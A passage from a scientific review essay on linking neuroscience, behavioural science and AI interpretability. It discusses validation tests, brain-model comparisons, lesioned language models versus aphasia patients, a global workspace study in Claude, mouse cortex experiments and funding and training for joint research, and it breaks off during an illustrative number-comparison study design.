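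The tools' success rates on systems whose workings are already known would be better evidence than either argument. Sun and Toneva (2026) ran such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, which gave them 600 networks whose procedures they knew.

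Their method is meant to test whether two networks use the same procedure, without identifying that procedure. It makes altered versions of each network that should preserve its procedure, then checks whether each network's activity is more similar to that of its own altered versions than to that of the other network. The score is close to 0 if this is consistently so and close to 1 if there is no difference.

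Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method could therefore detect both identical procedures and related ones. Because it compares representations, such comparisons can work when researchers have a suitable baseline.

Sun and Toneva then tried the method on language models that had to identify who received something in a sentence. Earlier research had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this and models in the Pythia family use another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This result is encouraging, but the test is weaker because the "right answer" came from other interpretability studies and could be wrong.

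The 600 networks also followed tidy procedures that people had written for one small task. A harder test would include trained networks that use an easy and a hard feature equally, networks with backup pathways, and random networks with nothing to find. False alarms matter as much as successes. Suppose a method finds the right circuit in 80 of 100 networks that contain one, but also reports a circuit in 40 of 100 that don't. Of the 120 circuits it reports, 40 would be false, or one third.

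For neuroscientists, the test should also resemble the conditions of their experiments. Researchers could hide most of the units, add noise and allow only interventions that affect many units at once. A method that failed even with full access would be a poor choice for studying a brain, but one that failed only under these restrictions might still be useful for artificial networks.

Researchers could use the same systems to test whether joining the fields helps. They could give identical networks, with the answers hidden, and equal time to teams of interpretability researchers and to mixed teams that included neuroscientists and behavioural scientists. If the mixed teams found more of the true mechanisms and reported fewer false ones, that would be direct evidence for working together. If they did no better, it might be enough for the fields to share benchmarks.

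## Whether findings carry over between brains and models

Even a reliable explanation of one network may not apply to any other. Joining the fields would be most useful if explanations did carry over, because researchers could then work out a mechanism in an artificial network, where they can inspect and change every part, and look for the same mechanism in a brain.

Most claims that a finding carries over between brains and models start from a similarity. Two systems are similar if their activity or behaviour varies together, for instance if both treat the same pairs of words as alike. They share a mechanism only if corresponding parts do corresponding jobs. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch show the same time all day, so the reading on one predicts the reading on the other almost perfectly, but one counts the swings of a weight and the other counts the vibrations of a crystal. Reading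 the dials would not reveal this difference, but laying both on their backs would, because the pendulum clock would stop and the watch would keep running.

### Layers and the timing of speech

One well-known similarity between brains and language models concerns the order of the steps in processing each word. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes implanted in patients listening to a half-hour story, and gave the same story to GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They used each layer's activations to predict brain activity at different delays after each word. In language areas, early layers best predicted activity at short delays, and later layers best predicted it at longer ones. This could mean that both process words in similar stages and in the same order.

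The match could also have a simpler explanation. A language model's first layer contains little more than the identity of the current word, while its last layer contains a prediction of the next word, which a listener hears a fraction of a second later. Later layers might therefore predict later brain activity just because they carry information about the next word. Researchers could check this by testing whether the match remains after controlling for the words that actually came next.

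Hadidi and colleagues (2025) traced much of the apparent alignment between language models and brains to fragile methods and confounds. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, followed up one of these problems, which arises because fMRI signals change slowly. Suppose a scanner records the brain every two seconds, and researchers set aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. Each test scan then has a 96 per cent chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. Since neighbouring scans look alike, any feature that changes slowly can help predict the test scans, even if it has nothing to do with language.

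To measure the problem, Binhuraib and colleagues used control features that contained no information about the story but were similar from one moment to the next. They used brain scans of 18 people who listened to a 56-minute story and 49 who listened to *The Little Prince*. Scores were substantially higher when the researchers split the scans at random than when they kept whole stretches of time together. Removing the scans next to each boundary lowered the scores further.

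Some of the similarity seems to be real, though. In a third dataset, researchers tested the predictions on a story that was not in the training data, so information could not leak between neighbouring scans in the training and test sets. Features from language models still predicted activity in language areas better than the rate of words, fixed lists of word meanings or features from speech models did. Larger language models also tended to do better. The brain's response to a word therefore probably depends on context in ways that language models capture, but researchers can't tell from this result how the brain uses context. Electrodes record much faster signals than fMRI does, so researchers would have to measure separately how much leakage affects studies like Goldstein's.

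### Single units with counterparts elsewhere

Two systems with similar overall activity may have very different parts, so a stricter test is whether their single units match. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a theoretical reason to expect such matches. They assume that the data vary along a limited number of hidden variables, which for images might include size and curvature, and that a network learns to classify the data.

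If the network has at least as many units as there are variables that matter for the task, the part of its activity that affects the answers is, in the best solution, a weighted mixture of those variables. If it has fewer units, the best solution generally distorts them. Each unit represents exactly one variable in the special case where the numbers of units and variables are equal, the variables and activity are never negative, and strong activity is penalized. This result resembles the argument about energy use that Whittington and Dorrell made for pairs of neurons. Two systems that learned from the same data under these conditions would have the same units in a different order, so a finding about a unit in one system would carry over to its counterpart in the other.

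These conditions are strict, and a network may also fail to find the best solution. Zhou and Klindt trained small networks on data with five hidden variables. Only 3 of 10 networks came close to having one variable per unit (a score of at least 0.90 out of 1) within a million training steps. When training also penalised large weights, all 10 did. When the researchers gave half of the variables' values a negative sign, the match between units and variables almost disappeared.

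They then tested the theory on real systems. If it is right, units that respond more clearly to one recognisable kind of thing should have closer matches in other systems. They used an automated score to measure how clearly each unit responds in this way, and found the unit in another system that correlated with it most strongly.

This was true in all twelve comparisons among four image-recognition networks, and more weakly among three small language models. The brain data were recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen the same 3,200 images. The correlation between clarity and quality of match was 0.158 for 110 neurons in one monkey (p = 0.099) and 0.135 for 58 neurons in the other (p = 0.31).

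Neither result is statistically significant. Even if both were accurate, clarity would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how well a neuron was matched. But the samples were too small for these results to be evidence against the theory. With 58 neurons, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, and researchers would need roughly 350 neurons to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15. The abstract overstates this evidence when it lists macaque cortex among the data that validate the theory.

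The monkey results also can't show that findings carry over between brains and artificial networks, because Zhou and Klindt matched each monkey's neurons with the other monkey's neurons, not with units in a network. Noisy recordings could also be a simpler explanation for a positive correlation between clarity and matching. A neuron with noisy recordings will seem less clear and will correlate less with every other neuron. Researchers could rule this out by comparing only neurons that respond equally reliably to repeats of the same image.

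### A model of visual cortex small enough to read

Another approach is to train a model on recordings from the brain and then make it small enough to understand. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Benjamin Cowley and colleagues did this for V4, an intermediate area of the visual system. They showed macaques carefully chosen natural images and recorded which neurons fired. They trained large models that predicted these responses over 30 per cent better than competing models did, then compressed the large models to about a thousandth of their size.

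Cowley and colleagues could then examine how the compact model worked. All of its model neurons first broke the image down into simple features such as edges and colours. Each then combined these features differently, which gave it its particular preference. One group of V4 neurons responded strongly to dots. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory connects these cells with faces, since eyes are dots that carry a lot of information, but this explanation of the cells' purpose is speculative.

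One complaint about modelling a brain with a large network is that neuroscientists then have two systems they don't understand. The study partly answers this complaint, because if the small model predicts about as well as the large one, most of the large model's size was unnecessary for predicting these neurons. The study combines neuroscience with machine learning, but the announcement mentions no behavioural test, so it is unclear what the monkeys use the dot cells for.

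It also leaves open whether a real V4 neuron gets its preference in the same way as the model neuron. Several small models could make equally good predictions in different ways. One easy check would be to train and compress the model many times from different starting points. If the dot neurons always combined the same features, the mechanism would at least not be an accident of one training run. If they combined different features each time, there would be little reason to expect any one of those combinations in the monkey.

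### Damaging a language model as a stroke damages a brain

The most ambitious attempt to combine all three kinds of evidence comes from the University of South Carolina. It concerns aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. For more than 150 years, neurologists have inferred what parts of the brain do from the abilities that people lose when those parts are damaged. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, want to use this knowledge as an outside check on claims about language models. Their procedure has five steps:

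1. They take patients' brain scans and test results, and fit a formula that estimates where a stroke did its damage from the kinds of errors the patient makes.
2. They damage a language model by adding random noise to some of the weights in one of its layers.
3. They give the damaged model the same tests and sort its errors into the same categories.
4. They put the model's errors into the patients' formula, which returns an imaginary stroke.
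5. They find the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, average their actual brain damage, and measure how well it correlates with the imaginary stroke. They compare this with the result for random groups of five patients.

The database covered 410 patients, of whom 214 had suitable data on picture naming and 184 on sentence completion. The model was LLaVA 1.6, which is open, has 13 billion weights and can answer questions about pictures. The researchers varied which of its 40 layers they damaged, how many units they affected and how strong the noise was. They left out settings in which the model made almost no errors, almost never answered, or made almost only one kind of error.

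In the naming test, patients with similar errors matched the imaginary stroke better than random patients did in 1,333 of 1,987 settings (67.1 per cent). In the sentence completion test, they did so in 1,522 of 2,228 (68.3 per cent). The improvements were small, with the correlation rising by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

These percentages seem to show that a damaged language model resembles a damaged brain, but they may show very little about the model. For each of 24 brain regions, the formula has the form

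$$\hat d = b + \sum_k w_k e_k$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated damage to the region, $e_k$ is the proportion of responses in category $k$, and $b$ and $w_k$ are numbers fitted to the patients. The only thing the language model contributes is its list of proportions. Averaging the damage in the five most similar patients is another way of estimating what the formula estimates, which is the usual damage in people who make errors in those proportions. Both estimates come from the same patients, so they should tend to agree wherever the proportions came from.

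If someone made up a set of results at random, with 40 per cent correct answers, 25 per cent no response and the rest divided among the other categories, the formula would return the damage typical of people with such results. The five nearest patients would tend to have that damage, so the made-up results would seem to correspond to human strokes. Fridriksson and colleagues write that their method does not guarantee agreement, and it could fail for a set of errors unlike any patient's. But they report that the model's errors fell within the range of the patients' errors. They compared the model with randomly chosen patients, but a comparison with made-up errors is still missing. Until someone makes it, the 67 and 68 per cent figures are mainly evidence that the formula works on people.

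The formula works only moderately well even on people. It predicted damage best in a bundle of fibres connecting the front and back of the brain, where it accounted for 26 per cent of the variation using naming errors and 21 per cent using sentence completion. The study's very small p-values are also hard to interpret, because thousands of settings of a single model are not independent. Adding slightly more noise to the same layer produces similar errors and often leads to the same five patients.

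A second finding has the same weakness. The formula linked settings that produced mostly errors of meaning to imaginary strokes in the brain's ventral stream, the lower language pathway, and settings that produced mostly errors of sound to strokes in the dorsal stream, the upper one. This agrees with what neurologists know about patients, but the formula had learned the connection from patient data. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be inherited from that data.

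Two results don't depend on the formula. The model made the most errors of meaning when the researchers damaged its middle layers, roughly 8 to 20, and still performed fairly well after damage to the first five. It also made far fewer errors of sound than people with aphasia do. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed both results. Behavioural research made a clear contribution here by supplying the clinical categories.

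Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, which compared the model's errors directly with patients' errors, without the imaginary strokes. They used naming results from 278 patients and tried 4,000 kinds of damage on the same model, repeating each with 50 different random choices. The table gives the categories and the patients' average results on the 175 pictures.

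| Response | Example for a picture of a butterfly | Average number per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | 82.7 |
| Related meaning | moth | 7.3 |
| Similar sound, real word | buttercup | 20.3 |
| Related meaning and similar sound | dragonfly | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | hammer | 10.7 |
| Invented word | flitterfly | 14.0 |
| No response | "I don't know" | 38.4 |

Yang and colleagues found a kind of damage that reproduced the numbers in all seven categories for 79.5 per cent of patients, and in at least six for 97.8 per cent. They based how close a match had to be on the results of 156 people who had taken the test twice, a sensible standard because nobody gets exactly the same result each time. With 4,000 kinds of damage to choose from, some matches would occur by luck. They therefore compared their results with simulated ones, as the first study should have done, and report that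 the matches depended on how the numbers combined across categories and not just on the range of each category.

The main exception is that the model rarely produced real words that sound like the right answer, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". In the patients, these were the most common kind of wrong word, making up more than a third of the total. Fridriksson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People assemble a word from its sounds, and a stroke can disturb this assembly. A language model produces whole words or large fragments of words, so it has no equivalent step to damage.

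Another result counts against a close analogy with strokes. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study, damaging only the units most involved in naming. The matches were about as good as when they damaged units from the whole layer, differing by roughly one percentage point. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust. But neurologists can learn what a region does only because damage in different places has different effects. If it hardly matters which units in a layer the researchers damage, they can learn little about what those units do from a match with a patient.

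Counting errors by category also leaves out which pictures a patient got wrong. Two people can each make seven errors of meaning on different pictures. A stricter test would use half of the pictures to find the damage that best matches a patient, then predict which of the remaining pictures that patient will fail to name. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one based on each word's frequency and length, since patients may find rare and long words harder.

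The public claims go further than the evidence. Fridriksson is chief executive of ALLT.AI, which has patents on the method, as the first study discloses. In *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), the company announced that the model had failed like a human brain and that nobody had done this before. Yet *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) had already described how researchers damaged parts of a language model to imitate two types of aphasia and compared its output with patients' speech. The new element was the use of scans showing where the strokes were. In Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, which covers the first study's publication in the journal *Patterns*, Fridriksson says more carefully that the patterns of failure correspond but the actual structures do not.

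The first study drew on all three fields, but the patients' scans were a weak test of the language model because almost any believable set of errors would have passed. The follow-up used fewer kinds of evidence but tested the model more strictly, and the model failed on errors of sound.

### A theory of the brain applied to Claude

Theories can also cross from one field to another. Global workspace theory is an account of why people are aware of only a little of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture and turning lines into words, but can easily describe an image that comes to mind. According to the theory, many specialised systems work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use.

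Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with one property of conscious information, that people can report it. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the layer's activity at one position in a text affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

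$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions and a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's table for turning activity into words gives one direction in the layer's activity for each word. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the word now or later. The J-space is the set of patterns that can be built from a few of these directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity.

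The researchers then tested whether the J-space has the other properties the theory describes. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. They also had the model read a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked what language the passage was in, and it answered the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space activity likewise left most basic abilities intact and mainly harmed tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

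These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between a model and a brain scan. The theory predicted a division between flexible and automatic processing, and the researchers found one in a system that nobody had designed to have it. Gurnee and colleagues also report that many later parts of the model read from the J-space, and they compare this to broadcasting. Some breadth of influence was to be expected, because they had selected the J-space's directions for their average effect on later output. Their finding that many earlier parts also write to the J-space is more informative, because they did not select for that.

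Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the discovery a landmark but list several differences between Claude and the brain.

| | Human workspace, according to the theory | J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
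|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Very small; most estimates of working memory are 3 or 4 items | About 25 words at once, perhaps forming only about six separate ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none, after about a quarter of a second | Settles abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence; competition for entry only partly shown |
| Physical basis | Cells with long-distance connections, densest in certain regions | Directions in ordinary units that also carry other information |
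| Maintenance | Signals that circulate between regions | One pass through the layers for each word, without loops |

How much these differences matter depends on the question. The J-space is a reasonable candidate for a workspace if that means whatever makes information available for report and reasoning. But if a workspace also requires circulating signals, a language model lacks part of the mechanism. Dehaene and colleagues think the physical details are largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but important in neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space shares many of the workspace's functions and some of its structure.

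Another reason for caution is that global workspace theory is one of several competing accounts of consciousness, and its developers have an interest in seeing it succeed elsewhere. A result in Claude can't show that the theory is true of people. It also doesn't settle whether Claude experiences anything, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out after reproducing a small example on an open model. Neel Nanda, who wrote one of the invited comments, also repeated some of the experiments on an open model, so the basic method doesn't seem to depend on access to Claude.

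The theory may be most useful for the experiments it suggests. Dehaene and colleagues propose showing the same picture at different contrasts to a model that can process images. If entry into the J-space resembles conscious access, activity in the early layers should rise gradually with contrast, while activity in the J-space should switch on suddenly at some threshold. At that threshold, the picture should enter the J-space fully on some runs and not at all on others.

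The original theory predicted that conscious information in the brain depends partly on dedicated cells, whereas Claude's J-space consists of overlapping patterns in units that also do other things. Dehaene and colleagues suggest looking for a similar code in large recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where some recent results hint at one. They still expect the brain to have specialised cells.

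### A mechanism found in one system and confirmed in the other

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes working in both directions between brains and artificial networks. Researchers can extract a mechanism from a network and use it to form hypotheses about the brain, or start from a match between a brain and a network and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. They then revise their accounts of both in light of differences between the brain and the network.

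To show that two systems share a mechanism, researchers would need to intervene in the second system. After finding the mechanism in the first, they would state in advance what should happen in the second when they change a particular part. A rival explanation would have to predict a different result. With the two clocks, someone who thought both contained pendulums would predict that both stop when laid flat, and testing this would immediately show that it was wrong.

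Cowley's compact model of V4 probably comes closest to such a test. Suppose the model predicted that a neuron that responds to dots depends on curved edges and ignores colour. Experimenters could first show the monkey dots with the curved edges disguised, which should weaken the neuron's response, but this would test only how the neuron responds to images. They could then briefly silence cells in an earlier visual area that respond to curved edges, and separately silence those that respond to colour. If only silencing the curved-edge cells weakened the neuron's response to dots, the model would have correctly predicted part of the circuit.

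Scientists can't damage people's brains to test a prediction about aphasia, but they can compare existing patients. They could match a damaged model to each patient using only naming results, then use it to predict how that patient completes sentences. Its predictions would need to be more accurate than copying the results of other patients with similar naming errors. Success would show that the model captures how the patients' difficulties are connected, but researchers would still have to show that the damaged layer does the same job as the damaged part of the brain.

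The workspace is easier to test in the artificial network. If researchers find the sudden threshold that Dehaene and colleagues predict, they could block the J-space without altering the early layers. Those layers should still register the picture, but the model should no longer be able to say what it shows or use it in reasoning. To test the prediction from model to brain, about overlapping patterns in the prefrontal cortex, experimenters would have to replace one pattern with another without changing the cells' other signals. Dehaene and colleagues describe the equivalent swap in Claude as an experiment that neuroscientists can still only dream of.

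## What an integrated research programme would need

To test a prediction from an artificial network in an animal, researchers first need a task that both can do, and then need to agree on what the results would show. They also need somewhere to store the data and people who can work on both systems. Different groups have proposed ways to meet each of these needs, mostly without reference to one another.

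### Tasks between the laboratory and the wild

*Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), an essay from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a shift in neuroscience from tightly controlled tasks towards recording from animals that behave freely. Free behaviour is closer to what brains evolved for, but the neural activity is harder to explain because much of it depends on things the experimenter neither set nor measured.

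The essay recommends puzzles, games and play, which leave a player some freedom but have a definite mathematical structure. Many species play, and a game limits the procedures that could produce good performance. For example, in one game two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player wins by always leaving the opponent a multiple of four. Someone who has found this rule can apply it to a pile of any size, while someone who has memorised good moves for piles of up to 20 will probably make mistakes with a pile of 37. Because researchers know the rule, they can check whether a player's neurons or activations represent the remainder when the pile size is divided by four.

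Some of the tools for this already exist. Ba and colleagues built DUNL, a relative of the sparse autoencoders used on language models, which splits one neuron's activity into overlapping responses to separate events:

$$\text{activity}(t) = \sum_k \sum_i a_{k,i}\, h_k(t - t_{k,i})$$

Here $h_k$ is the typical shape of response type $k$, and $a_{k,i}$ is its strength when it occurs for the $i$-th time, at moment $t_{k,i}$. The method separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one part for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. It works on single trials, so researchers don't have to average over many repetitions.

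A person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether the components are the true ones. Games would help, because researchers could check a component against the known state of play. But the case for games is so far only an argument. To support it, researchers would have to collect data from people, animals and networks playing the same games, and show that they can recover mechanisms more reliably from games than from ordinary laboratory tasks.

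### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose principles for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They start with measurement, because a result can depend on the method used to obtain it. In activation patching, for example, it can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the effect. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99 normally, 0.01 on the corrupted input and 0.10 after researchers patch one component. The patch restores 9 per cent of the behaviour if they measure it in probabilities, but 26 per cent if they use the logarithm of the odds. Both figures are correct, but researchers who each report only one may give different impressions of how important the component is.

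The next principle is to treat the choice between explaining behaviour by single units or by populations as a hypothesis. Researchers who search for single neurons will tend to explain behaviour by single neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode what an animal was doing after excluding the neurons individually selective for it. In image networks, however, changing certain single units does alter the output. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a selective unit should ask whether the rest of the population is sufficient without it, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should ask whether a few units are sufficient.

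Probes can find information that a system doesn't use, such as grammatical properties that a language model didn't need for the task it learned. Researchers should therefore remove or change the information a probe finds and see whether later processing changes as expected.

A successful intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Suppose patching a component changes a model's answer when it picks the larger of two numbers. The component might carry the size of the first number or the decision "the first is larger". To find out, a researcher could give the model 42 and 71 and insert the component's activity from a run on 60 and 10. If the component carries size, the model should still answer 71, because 60 is smaller than 71. If it carries the decision, the model should answer 42. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the proposed operation in advance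 and say which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

### Silencing one or both sides of a mouse's motor cortex

Once researchers know what several components do, they still have to find out how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the experiments mentioned earlier, in which researchers silenced one or both sides of a frontal area in mice preparing a movement. In a typical version, a mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits a second or two, and then licks left or right depending on where the pole was. During the wait, activity on both sides of the frontal area maintains the plan.

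The two sides could be organised in several ways, which recordings alone would not separate. Simple versions of each make different predictions about what happens to the plan when experimenters disturb it:

| Organisation | Silence one side briefly | Cut the connection between the sides | Silence both sides briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps the plan alone and cannot help the other | Silenced side does not recover | Both keep it | Neither recovers |
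| The sides can keep the plan only together | Neither recovers | Both lose it | Neither recovers |
| Each side can keep the plan and restore the other | Silenced side recovers | Both keep it | Neither recovers |
| A third region keeps the plan and sends it to both | Silenced side recovers | Both keep it | Both recover |

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) carried out all three experiments in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* and found the pattern in the third row. They needed to silence both sides because the other two experiments could not have ruled out a third region that stores the plan by itself.

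Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) later complicated this picture in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*. They recorded from both sides at once while silencing one of them, in 39 mice over 135 sessions. They scored each side by the fraction of its ability to distinguish left from right movements that remained while the other side was silent. If neurons normally fire 3 more spikes per second before one movement than before the other, and the difference falls to 2.4, the score is 0.8.

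In many mice, both sides scored well. In others, silencing the left side erased the plan on the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right side tended to dominate. Changing which pole position meant "lick left" did not have this effect.

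The differences between mice also predicted how well they recovered, with the best recovery when each side could keep the plan while the other was silent. On average, silencing one side lowered performance only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent correct, and by the end of the wait the neurons had regained about 78 per cent of their normal selectivity. But these averages combine sessions in which the plan came back with sessions in which it did not.

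*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* applies the same logic to a midbrain structure that exchanges signals with the frontal area. If several regions can each maintain a choice, the network should recover quickly from a brief disturbance to one of them. A lasting bias would mean that the disturbed region can determine the choice in the others, and disturbing the superior colliculus produced one. An account of the two sides of the frontal area therefore covers only part of the mechanism.

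The final principle of Hu and colleagues is to look for what stays the same across individuals, training runs and conditions. "The side that receives the touch signal tends to drive the other, when either does" holds up better by this test than "the left side drives the right", which depends on where the pole was. Similarly, when researchers retrain sparse autoencoders on an artificial network from a different starting point, individual features may change while the larger space they occupy stays much the same. In some language models, the procedure a circuit carries out is also more stable than its particular components.

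These principles would probably have prevented several of the mistakes described earlier, but researchers would still have to judge how much of a behaviour a mechanism has to explain, and how many other levels to check before stopping. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so two teams could follow every principle and still disagree about whether they had found one. The principles could be tested on known-answer systems, where researchers who apply them should report fewer false mechanisms than researchers who don't.

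### One model for many recordings

Even with agreed tasks and rules, the results would still be scattered across many animals and laboratories. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* proposes combining them in a shared model. "Neurocybernetic" means that the model treats the brain as a controller that acts through a body, senses the result and adjusts. The argument for pooling data is that nobody could observe one animal in enough situations, even over its whole life, to cover the behaviour its brain evolved to produce.

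The proposal builds on state-space models, which explain recordings by a hidden state that changes over time:

$$d\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u})\,dt + d\eta, \qquad \mathbf{y} \sim P\big(\mathbf{y} \mid g(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{u}$ is the input, $\eta$ is random disturbance and $\mathbf{y}$ is what researchers record. For an animal tracking its heading, $\mathbf{z}$ is the heading, $f$ describes how turning changes it, and $g$ describes how strongly each recorded cell fires at each heading. Two laboratories that record from different cells each need their own $g$ but may be able to share $f$.

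Animals and tasks can also differ in $f$ itself. One existing model handles this by giving each dataset a position on a two-dimensional map, and the position determines the dynamics. After training on data from monkeys that reached for targets, the model could fit a new animal with far fewer trials than the usual thousands.

The proposed programme has three stages. Researchers would first train a large network on sensory input, behaviour and neural recordings, so that it can fill in missing parts of the behaviour and recordings. They would then use this network to teach a smaller state-space model, which would control a simulated body and learn from the consequences of its actions. Finally, they would teach a third model whose parts correspond to brain areas or cell types. The large model would be a step towards an explanation, much as Centaur helped psychologists find a short formula.

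Parts of this exist, but according to the proposal, no current approach does all of it. One obstacle is that every recording session samples different neurons, so each needs its own $g$. As the data grow, a model might use most of its capacity for these translations instead of the shared dynamics. Predictions of mouse brain activity have kept improving up to a few hundred sessions, but nobody knows whether this will continue with thousands of more varied ones.

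Researchers also lack a good test of whether the smaller model has inherited the larger one's causal structure or only its outputs. Interpretability researchers could help by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. Matching effects would still show only that the two models work alike. Different dynamics can fit the same recordings, and under the proposal, researchers would report that ambiguity.

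The largest new data collection, described in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), consists of ten series of experiments that will provide data for a single model of the human brain. In the first series, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers scan them separately with a powerful MRI scanner, to find where activity occurs, and with magnetic sensors, to follow its timing. This combines brain data with behaviour in tasks that involve more than passive viewing. But scanning does not alter brain activity, so causal claims would need other evidence. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), collecting the data will take five years, and the project still faces questions about whether it is useful and feasible.

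### People, training and money

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation supported in August 2025. They describe neuroscience and AI as only loosely connected, and call for new training programmes and for students and postdoctoral researchers to spend at least two or three months in a laboratory from another discipline. For the biggest problems, they suggest learning from how CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory) and the Webb space telescope are organised.

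The participants also listed obstacles. Students and postdocs complained that it is hard to take classes or collaborate across departments. The wider group mentioned heavy jargon, too few visible successes, and most AI researchers' indifference to neuroscience. These are the opinions of people who chose to attend a NeuroAI workshop, but they are more believable because they are criticisms of the participants' own field.

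The workshop's five topics were embodiment, language, robotics, learning and brain-inspired hardware. Its main aim was to use neuroscience to build better AI, and explaining trained networks was a smaller concern. But the exchanges it proposed would suit interpretability well. In two months, a machine-learning researcher could probably learn how neuroscientists design controls for a decoder, though not how to train monkeys for experiments.

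New courses have begun to appear. The University of Cambridge was due to welcome the first students to a master's degree in NeuroAI and intelligent systems in autumn 2026, according to NDTV's *Cambridge University's New Institute To Study What Shapes Brain Health*. *Bridging the Neuro-AI Chasm* (2026), from INCF, an international organisation for neuroscience data, summarises a proposal for retraining neuroscientists, based on the concern that AI tools now produce results faster than researchers can judge them. Students would struggle with real scientific problems and learn to question the tools' results. Interpretability researchers need a different course, on designing experiments and interpreting errors and response times.

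Most of the funding calls cover part of what a joint programme would need:

- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) says that any relevant technical method was welcome, and *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* gives the amounts as $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. A team with neuroscientists could apply, but it would have to show that they help to catch deception.
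- Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* comes closer to joining the fields, since it lists both brain-aligned models and biologically inspired interpretability tools. The institute is changing the programme's focus, though, and expects to fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.
- Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *AI and Neuroscience Grants* offered Stanford teams up to $125,000 for one year and required at least two independent lead researchers.
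- IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI consortium, offers up to $25,000 per project. Its call covers tools for processing stimuli and behaviour, as well as simulated datasets for checking trained models, which could include known-answer systems.
- Larger public programmes support the neuroscience side. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* asks for interpretable models and for knowledge to flow in both directions between biology and computing. ANR's *Call for international proposals in Computational Neuroscience* describes a joint programme of French, American and other agencies that pays for shared data as well as research.

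Behavioural science gets the least attention in these descriptions. It appears as data to process, and seldom as a discipline whose researchers would help choose the research question.

### An illustration: one study of number comparison

The following design is only an illustration, and a real study would need pilot work. The design would test whether people compare numbers by their positions on a noisy mental line or by how strongly they associate each symbol with "small" or "large", the two explanations described earlier.

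The subjects are people, two monkeys and a hundred small artificial networks that process the same pictures. All learn two sets of six unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 1 to 6. They first learn each symbol's value by matching it to a display with that many dots. They then practise choosing the larger of two symbols, but never see 3 and 4 together.

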